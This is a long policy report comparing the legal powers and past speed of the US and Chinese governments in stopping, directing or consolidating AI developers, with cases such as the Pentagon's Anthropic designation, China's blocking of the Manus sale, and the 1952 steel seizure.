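# The timing of state control over AI in the United States and China

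## The question and the terms it needs

Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments now treat those systems as a matter of national security. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from two advanced models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco developer. At about the same time, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources and ran in The Standard as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Analysts are now asking whether either government will take control of the companies as well, and which could do it sooner.

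The two states deal with their companies in different ways. In March 2026 China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, called two founders of the AI start-up Manus to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules because they had sold the company to the American firm Meta for $2 billion, and told them they could not leave China. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed people. By August China had blocked the sale and Manus was returning to independence, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

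Also in March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and ordered the company's Claude models out of defense work. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company sued the government in two courts. It won in California on August 27 and lost in Washington on September 25, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company then asked the Washington court to reconsider.

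The cases differ in what each government did, as well as in the country. Chinese officials undid a sale between two companies, while the Pentagon changed its own list of suppliers. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though the company could sue. The exclusion did not cripple Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

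### Three claims

A common prediction starts from this contrast. It contains three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others hold:

- (a) China could bring its AI developers under one command sooner than the United States could.
- (b) The United States would respond by nationalizing its own developers.
- (c) The speed of AI progress decides whether the difference in timing matters.

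Claim (a) is about ability, so it could be true even if Chinese leaders never want a merger. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from summer 2026, calls the idea that Beijing could nationalize its developers overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading". It argues that a government with so many other means of pressure has little need to seize anything.

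Claim (b) is causal, so American public ownership alone would not confirm it. President Trump spoke warmly of a public share in AI companies in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity, with the stated purpose of letting citizens share in the gains (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Both proposals can be explained without a Chinese move. American events could also influence China. The Cairo Review names an American breakthrough as perhaps the most important condition under which Beijing would consider harder measures.

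### Terms for speed and distance

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Manus became known for its agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), not for a frontier model of its own, so its case is only indirect evidence of how Chinese officials would treat DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Training a model takes *compute*, meaning specialized chips and time on them. Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). A government can therefore put pressure on a developer through its chips, data centers and electricity as well as through its managers.

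*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The usual mechanism is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In a fast takeoff, which lasts weeks or months, a model might do a good researcher's work in January and outpace every human researcher by May. A slow takeoff spreads the same change over years, say from 2027 to 2033. Informed people do not know which to expect, or when. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

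The *response lag* is the time from a government's recognition of a trigger to effective control. Both ends are hard to date. The Cairo Review says the start of a takeoff has no clear definition and expects nothing as unmistakable as the first atomic test in 1945, so officials may argue for weeks about whether anything has happened. The end of the lag is hard to date because an order can take months to carry out. President Trump announced the removal of Anthropic from federal supply chains on February 27, 2026, and the Pentagon's formal decision followed four days later, but the department allowed up to 180 days for the removal.

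A *lead* is the time by which one country's best developer is ahead of the other's. If the best Chinese model in October matches the best American model from April, the American lead is six months. Outsiders can measure this only on models they can use, and the strongest models may stay inside the companies. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their firms can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The lead in unreleased models could be longer or shorter than the lead in public ones.

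A *decisive strategic advantage* is a technological superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. An example would be cyber tools that could shut down every rival's power grid and military communications before any of them could respond. A lead in AI does not automatically become such an advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a possible "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They list keeping the lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties, and they think the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

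A hypothetical example shows how these terms bear on claim (c). Suppose Chinese officials would need three months to gain effective control of their developers and American officials would need nine. That six-month difference would last the whole of a takeoff that ran from March to August, but only a tenth of one that lasted five years. In the longer takeoff, American officials would have most of the period left to catch up.

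### The ladder of state control

*State control* means a government's effective say over what a developer trains, releases, or does with its compute, whoever owns the company. It comes in degrees. The Cairo Review predicts that the American government will move through four stages: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and, after a failure or a crisis, hard nationalization. Visibility covers both a company's duty to report and the government's own testing. This report counts those two separately, making five levels of control, because a company can report honestly on a model that nobody outside has examined.

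| Rung | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Learn of large training runs, safety tests and computing clusters | President Biden's executive order of 2023, which required such reports (The Cairo Review) |
| Testing | Examine a model before the public gets it | The executive order of 2026, with a voluntary 30-day channel for early access (The Cairo Review) |
| Permission | Forbid or delay a training run, a release, a sale or a group of customers | The American order of June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's models (The Standard) |
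| Direction | Set priorities, claim computing capacity, place classified work inside the firm | The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic refused (The National Law Review) |
| Ownership or full command | Appoint the managers and decide everything they decide | None among frontier developers in late 2026 |

The rungs do not have to come in order, and a government's hold on a high one can be weak. The American government used the permission rung in June 2026 without a general law on model releases. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases. His first appeal, in September, had produced no new law, according to Ya Libnan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture because start-ups, unlike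 large companies, cannot absorb the cost of such rules.

*Nationalization* in the strict sense is the highest level of state control, in which the state takes ownership of a company or full control of its operations. *Soft nationalization* is control that grows through many partial measures, such as testing, contracts, stakes and restrictions, without a change of ownership. Much of the disagreement over claim (b) arises because some writers use "nationalization" for both. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalization and concludes that it has already begun, but by the strict definition it has not begun in either country.

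Small public stakes are hard to place on any ladder of state control, because a government can have a share of the profits without a say in decisions. Kalash recommends separating the two by having a public fund hold the shares, with capped or suspended voting rights and no power over what models produce. Anthropic already separates them among its private owners. Asianet Newsable reports that its founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through shares that carry no economic rights. A trust elects most of the board. A government with 5 percent of such a company might have less control over it than a regulator that owns no shares but can refuse a release.

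### Stopping, directing and merging

"Control" often refers to any of three powers. A *stop order* forbids or suspends something, such as a release, a listing or a sale. A *directing order* makes a firm do something, such as give access, change its priorities or use certain chips. *Consolidation* brings the compute, staff and models of several developers under one command.

Stop orders are the easiest to give and to check. Officials need to reach only one person or transaction, they can see afterwards whether the sale or release went ahead, and they don't need to understand how the model works. Directing a company takes continuous attention, because engineers can formally comply while holding back effort, and officials who know less than the engineers may not notice.

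The Anthropic dispute is a small example of a government being strong at stopping and weak at directing. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the company's restrictions, but it used its power to exclude Claude and ended up without the model. A threat to exclude can still work as a directing order on companies that would rather comply. Judge Karen Henderson made that point in her dissent from the Washington ruling, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She said that a contractor must now accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

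Consolidation is harder still. Somebody has to choose which company's model the merged project will build on, move some teams' work onto chips that other teams wrote their software for, and keep researchers who may have joined one firm to get away from another. Ordering teams to merge does not make them productive together. The Cairo Review makes this argument about China in particular, saying that a nationalized developer that loses its best researchers and answers mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. For the United States, the essay points to compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional questions that would be hard to settle quickly. For Barnett and Scher, how a central American project could bring in the other developers at all is an open research question.

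State ownership does not necessarily merge companies either. The Chinese state controls the country's three largest mobile operators, yet they still compete for subscribers. A government may therefore be able to halt any developer within days, and even buy one, while remaining far from having a single national project. Claim (a) needs evidence that developers are merging, and quick stop orders are weak evidence of that.

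### The developers and their owners

In late 2026 the main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and Microsoft holds a large stake in it. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable. Google belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly listed, as is Meta. xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Alibaba is publicly listed and ByteDance is private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 67.4 percent of the company, down from 81.65 percent in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed institutions were among the investors who diluted his stake. Neither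 government owns a majority of any of these companies.

### Kinds of evidence

Law is evidence of what officials have the power to order and who can object, though sometimes only after a court has ruled. The two judgments on Anthropic interpreted two statutes with similar wording. The California court held that its statute covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which Anthropic was not. The Washington court read the other statute to cover any supplier that manipulates how a product works, whatever the motive. Chinese statutes leave out much of what officials can do, because officials there also act through party channels and informal guidance.

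Cases have dates, so they show how quickly a government acted. But there are few of them, and the Chinese ones often rely on unnamed sources. A government might also need only days in an emergency to do what takes it months in a quiet year. Older takeovers and crash programs add examples of states actually merging rival efforts, but the technologies and companies involved were unlike today's.

Simulation games, in which participants play ministers and executives in an invented crisis, are evidence of what informed people expect governments to do. So are written scenarios and forecasts. The games may make nationalization look easier than it is, because a player who nationalizes an imaginary company faces no lawsuit and loses no engineers.

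Simple models of timing can show what follows from a given response lag, lead and length of takeoff, but the lags have to come from law and cases. Claim (a) therefore rests mostly on law and cases, and claim (c) mostly on models. Claim (b) has the least support because no American government has yet faced a Chinese consolidation, so it relies on games and forecasts instead of experience.

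## What each government may order under its own law

Neither China nor the United States has a statute for taking over an AI developer. Officials who wanted to do so would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The Chinese laws deal mostly with internet content, data and foreign investment. Many of the American laws go back to the Korean War or to Cold War controls on exports and secrets. How much power these laws give officials depends on their wording and on who can stop an official who reads them broadly.

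### China: influence inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any workplace with three or more full Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions. In private companies such as ByteDance, the committee has a smaller formal role. It promotes Party policy, and guides and supervises the company's compliance with the law. It has no legal power to appoint the chief executive or assign the company's compute to a project. But executives often belong to the committee, so officials can guide the company through it without leaving a public record.

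Founders' political posts are another such channel. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) notes that the heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com hold positions in national political bodies. It also cites a study of China's top 100 private companies, in which only five founders or controlling owners had no formal ties to the party-state.

Special management shares, better known as golden shares, are small stakes that give officials a formal vote and rights far beyond the stake's size. The Party proposed them in 2013 for state media companies, and officials later extended them to private internet firms. Typically, a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, buys 1 percent of an operating subsidiary and receives a board seat and a veto over certain decisions. According to the NZ Herald, China's media regulator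 advised state investors in 2016 to ask for at least 1 percent, a director and the right to review content. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, found that the stakes in Sina and ByteDance had given the government a director, vetoes over important corporate decisions and more say over content.

These are mainly powers to block decisions. The state's director can veto only what comes before the board, as Oman Observer's *China’s golden tech grab* points out. Boards vote on acquisitions and senior appointments, but managers and engineers usually decide which model gets the chips next month. A seat on a subsidiary's board also gives no vote on the parent company's board. The regulator's fund has invested in more than 40 technology firms, and most of those investments do not seem to carry golden-share rights. Caixin Global's *With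 Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) lists recent American, British and French deals that also include golden shares.

Ordinary state shareholdings in AI firms are small. Cheng and Lim found that they averaged 6.17 percent at the end of 2024 across 15 companies that the science ministry had named as national AI champions. Ten of the 15 had no state shareholding. The ministry chose these companies between 2017 and 2019, so the count leaves out ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The state can still take part in planning when it holds a minority stake. A subsidiary of the state operator China Mobile owned about 12 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2021. The subsidiary nominates a director who sits on the board's strategy committee, but it has promised not to buy more shares without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

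### China: the published rules

Foreign critics often quote China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. Other articles let intelligence agencies use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but the agencies must return them and compensate for losses. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. An agency that wanted a model for sorting intercepted messages could rely on this law fairly easily. The law would cover a training run for a national AI project only if officials called the whole project intelligence work.

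The Data Security Law of 2021 lets police and state security agencies obtain data they need for national security or criminal investigations, after an internal approval procedure. It forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. It defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which probably includes model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Officials could use the law to obtain a copy of a model or to keep one in the country, but it does not let them decide what a company trains.

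Registration before public release bears most directly on AI models. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a developer whose public service could shape opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice the procedure has several steps:

1. The developer tests the model against a long list of forbidden kinds of output.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration.
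3. Officials there and in Beijing put their own questions to the model.
4. The service opens once it has a registration number, typically after some months.

The filing system began with a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a much stronger model for its own research without having to register it under these rules.

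Cybersecurity review applies when a purchase by a critical infrastructure operator, or a platform's handling of data, may affect national security. Platforms with personal data on more than a million users must also pass a review before listing shares abroad. The first stage takes 30 working days, or 45 in complicated cases, and a special procedure for disputed cases normally adds another 90. Officials can open a review themselves and require the company to reduce the risk while the review is under way.

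China controls exports through published lists. The commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Since 2020 the catalogue has included the technology behind personalized recommendations, and officials can add other AI techniques. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, a company that is refused permission to export military or dual-use items can ask for reconsideration, but the second decision is final.

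China cancelled Meta's purchase of Manus under a different power, the security review of foreign investment. Many lawyers had expected it to use export controls, as Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* recounts. The review office can order the parties to dispose of shares or assets and to restore the situation before the deal. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* called this "ominous in theory, but unclear in practice", because neither company was in China. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, finds that China's leverage comes from the buyer's business with China, the founders' families there and any operations the company left there.

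China's Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 gives the government a basis for limiting travel by key staff. The law bars suspects in criminal cases from leaving the country, as well as anyone whose departure a State Council department believes might endanger national security or interests. The second ground could cover almost any leading AI researcher.

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to take property on a large scale. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide to mobilize the country when sovereignty, territorial integrity or security is under threat. Governments from county level up may then requisition civilian facilities and equipment if state reserves run short. They must return what they take and compensate for direct losses.

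### Published orders and informal guidance in China

Fines, export license refusals and orders to undo a sale all need a published legal basis, but the explanation can be minimal. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Manus decision was a single sentence that gave no reasons, and the firm inferred its legal basis from the name of the office that issued it. An exit ban also rests on published law, but officials don't have to publish the ban itself.

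In China, Party guidance needs no published basis, and neither does advice about which chips to buy or which researchers should stay in the country. Regulators often give such advice at a *yuetan*, a talk to which they summon a company's executives. Some regulations mention these talks, but a company that follows the advice has no formal decision to appeal. Companies also have few ways to challenge formal decisions. Security-review decisions on foreign investment are final, and courts may not hear suits against acts of state in defense or foreign affairs.

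### The United States: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 comes closest to giving the US government a power to direct companies. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The first lets the government issue priority orders, which put it ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Agencies issue such orders routinely, including for software. Under the second, broader power, the president may require a company to accept contracts and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have seldom had to interpret it.

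Several points are in dispute when the product is an AI model. Some federal agencies believe they can make a company accept orders for things it does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly and did not. A Commerce Department regulation partly supports him, because by default a company may reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply.

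Much then depends on what counts as a new item. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the wording on allocation arguably favors the government. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It would also raise the question of whether training decisions count as speech under the First Amendment, which no court has settled.

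The government has an easier legal case for compute than for models, because data centers are facilities in the ordinary sense of the word and an allocation order would cover capacity that already exists.

The DPA also limits when the government may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot be met without serious disruption to civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

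The remaining core powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, proposed moving the next expiry to December 11, 2026. The stopgap law that President Trump signed on September 2 runs to the same date, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A bill that passed a House committee 41 to 0 would renew the DPA for five years but allow Title I priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster.

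President Biden based his reporting rules for AI developers on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objected even to this, arguing that the Act is meant to increase and direct the production of tangible goods and that compulsory AI testing and reporting went beyond that purpose.

### The United States: powers to stop and to keep secret

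The president's main emergency economic power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least largely from abroad, he may block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could use this power against a foreign investor in an American developer or against sales of computing time to Chinese customers, but not to run a developer that Americans own. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act did not authorize President Trump's emergency tariffs, which makes it riskier to rely on other ambitious readings of the act.

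The Commerce Department can act faster through export controls. It can send one company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license, without first changing the general rules. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took this form and covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the legal basis as a section of the export regulations and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

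The legal theory is open to challenge. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, and a person who types a question into a model receives an answer, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department itself does not consider potential access a release. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. A company would therefore have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, and obey in the meantime.

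Supply-chain-risk designations apply only to the government's own purchasing. The Pentagon's statute does not bind other agencies. According to Lawfare, a government-wide exclusion requires separate orders from the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice to the company. In urgent cases, an agency can delay the notice for its own purchases.

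The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, contains the strictest secrecy rule in American law. Information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person working without government money. People who pass it on can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to stop its publication. A model that could explain weapon design might contain Restricted Data, but the Act does not cover AI training methods or model weights in general. The 1946 version also made the government the owner of nearly all facilities that produced nuclear fuel. Congress could write a similar law for AI, which would be the firmest legal basis for consolidation.

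### The duty to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value, when it takes private property for public use. The clause rarely stops a taking in advance, because courts usually let the government go ahead if the owner can sue for payment later. It probably covers models as well as buildings, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

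Other people who lose money may get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. A start-up whose rented chips went to a national project might well be in the same position.

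### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on seizure without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In late 1951, during the Korean War, American steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. A federal board recommended a wage increase, and the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices. The union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. A few hours before the strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

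Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again on April 21, but Congress did nothing. The companies had immediately gone to court. On April 9 one federal judge refused to intervene, but on April 29 another, David Pine, ruled against the government. An appeals court suspended Pine's order, and the Supreme Court took the case on May 3. The Court left the mills under government control for the time being but forbade Sawyer to change wages or working conditions without the companies' and the union's agreement.

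On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Two statutes did permit seizures, the requisition title of the DPA and a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected a general seizure power for labor disputes. Truman's authority as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property to keep domestic production going. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, pointed to the war and to earlier presidents who had acted first and asked Congress afterwards. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

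Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is at its greatest, and a court will normally uphold him. An order that a DPA allocation clearly covers would belong here.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which much depends on events and on whether Congress has quietly accepted what the president does. An order to pause a dangerous training run might belong here, if no statute covered it.
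3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

Justice Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category, in which a president acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized an AI developer without statutory authority would risk the same result, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, and a judge could read that as a refusal to allow such seizures.

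### The instruments compared

The times below are for a government in a hurry and assume that the company does not resist.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Time to take effect | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Party guidance and official talks | Stop and direct; merge only if the owners agree | Days | No court; owners and engineers can delay |
| China: golden share | Stop decisions that reach the board | The next board meeting | Managers who keep a matter off the agenda |
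| China: intelligence and data laws | Direct help with intelligence and handover of data | Days to weeks | In practice, only higher officials |
| China: model registration | Stop a public release | At once, by withholding a number | Higher officials |
| China: cybersecurity review | Stop a purchase, a foreign listing or a data practice | 30 to about 150 working days; interim limits sooner | Higher officials |
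| China: export and foreign-investment controls | Stop a sale or transfer abroad | Weeks to months | Higher officials |
| China: exit ban | Stop a person from leaving | The same day | The agency that imposed it |
| US: DPA priority order | Direct supply of existing products | 10 to 15 working days for the company to answer | Federal courts |
| US: DPA allocation | Direct the use of compute; perhaps part of a merger | Weeks, largely untested | Federal courts; Congress, by letting the Act lapse |
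| US: emergency economic powers | Stop transactions with a foreign interest | The same day | Federal courts; Congress, if it can override a veto |
| US: export-control letter | Stop foreign access | The same day | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| US: supply-chain designation | Stop government purchases | Days to months | Federal courts |
| US: Atomic Energy Act | Stop disclosure of nuclear secrets | At once | Federal courts |

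### An order to pool compute within 60 days

Suppose each government orders two rival developers to pool their compute for a single training run within 60 days. The larger developer owns its data centers, and the smaller one rents.

No ordinary peacetime law clearly lets Chinese officials order two private companies to combine their machines, so they would probably not begin with a statute. In the first week, after a decision by the top leadership, the state planner and the internet regulator would call in both founders. They could offer subsidies, cheap land and tax relief, which Cheng and Lim describe as ordinary regulatory tools in China, without mentioning the penalties for refusing. By the third week the companies' lawyers would be drafting a joint venture. It might need clearance under the Anti-Monopoly Law, but the antitrust agency answers to the same leadership. If the smaller company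 rented from a state telecom operator, officials could instruct the operator directly.

A founder who refused would face exit bans, tax inspections and trouble with registrations, but these penalties would not move any computing jobs to the other company's machines. Officials would need the founder's cooperation, new managers or a formal requisition to move them, and a requisition would require a decision on mobilization. The leadership could get that decision quickly, but other countries would see that China was preparing for an emergency.

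In the United States, the president would have stronger legal language to cite. He could invoke the allocation power on the first day and leave the details to the Commerce Department, whose regulations let it order a company to set capacity aside and to take particular actions. The smaller company's cloud provider would receive an order too. Because willful refusal is a crime, both developers would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein notes can come within days.

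If the judge refused to block the order, the pooling could continue during the lawsuit. Otherwise, it would stop until a higher court revived the order. The 1952 steel dispute took 55 days from seizure to final judgment. At that speed, the Supreme Court would rule five days before the deadline. The government would also have to pay for what it took. If the capacity would rent for $30 billion a year on the open market, each month of use would cost $2.5 billion.

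American officials could also try persuasion. A section of the DPA lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. That section stays in force even when the rest of the Act lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If companies signed such an agreement because they feared an allocation order, the process would look rather like the Chinese procedure.

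The likely results on day 60 differ less than the legal systems do. China might have a signed joint venture and some shared computing jobs running. The United States might have capacity set aside and a case before the courts, or the same kind of joint venture. In both countries, engineers would still have to connect data centers with different chips and networks. Neither order would make one company give its model weights to the other or oblige researchers to stay, though consolidation would require both.

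### Whether the texts mislead

One could object that this comparison relies too heavily on the text of the laws, and that in practice Chinese officials command less than is written in Chinese law, while a US president can do more in an emergency than is written in American law.

There is good evidence for the Chinese half. Cheng and Lim argue that the state works with private AI firms mostly through minority stakes and money, and that the firms help shape the rules that govern them. The Carnegie Endowment found that many provisions of the algorithm rules, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The April 2023 draft rules for generative AI required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which is impossible. Scholars and companies protested, and the final version three months later was softer. Even the National Intelligence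 Law requires cooperation only "in accordance with law".

The legal reply is that such limits matter only if somebody can enforce them against the state. A Chinese company can lobby before a rule appears, but it has little hope of a court order afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment also attributes the softer rules of 2023 to the government's own priorities, since officials had seen ChatGPT, thought China was behind and wanted growth. They chose to loosen control and could reverse that choice in a crisis. Cheng and Lim do not claim to have captured every channel of state influence. The objection is stronger when applied to directing private developers, because officials who could simply tell them what to build would have less reason to pay them for it.

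Statutes that few people remember support the American half. The section of the Selective Service Act that Truman did not use is still in force. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces from a private plant, if Congress has authorized the purchase, and take immediate possession of the plant if its owner refuses. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Either law might cover data centers, though no court has decided whether it does. Presidents have also stretched the DPA for decades. Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidize favored industries under an increasingly broad idea of national defense.

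The threat of a DPA order may be enough on its own, as with exclusion from Pentagon contracts, a point Rozenshtein takes from Baker. Courts can also defer to presidents in a foreign crisis. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of private claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

Truman, however, lost his case during a war. In the 55 days he held the mills, their existing managers kept running them and the Court barred him from changing the workers' terms of employment. A president who seized an AI developer on a doubtful legal basis might control its buildings for weeks but be unable to merge its research with a rival's.

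## How fast China's government has acted on technology firms

Several times since 2020, Chinese officials have stopped a technology company within two weeks of the event that alarmed them. They have taken much longer to make a company do something new, and there is no public record of them merging two rival AI developers.

### Ant Group and Didi

Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, a world record for a share listing. On October 24, Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had the mentality of pawnshops. Four financial regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on November 2. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, ten days after the speech, and Ant called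 off the Hong Kong listing.

The other changes that officials wanted took far longer. Ant agreed in April 2021 to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July, 32 months after the halted listing. In between, Ant's managers had to rework its lending business, and regulators had to decide what changes they would accept.

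Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. On July 4 it told app stores to remove the Didi app. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022. In July 2022, more than a year after the review began, the regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion, and in January 2023 it let the company register new users again. According to press reports at the time, officials had informally advised Didi to postpone the listing, but the company went ahead even though it earned nearly all its money in China.

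### DeepSeek's staff and chips

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous abroad, in January 2025. By March, the press had reported that its parent company was holding some employees' passports and that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. The government published no order. If the reports are right, key staff faced travel restrictions within about two months of the release. Such restrictions keep researchers available for a national project, but they do not let officials decide what the researchers work on.

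In the clearest example of a directing order, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to an August 2025 Financial Times report that cited unnamed people. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. The trouble delayed the model's release, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for running the finished model.

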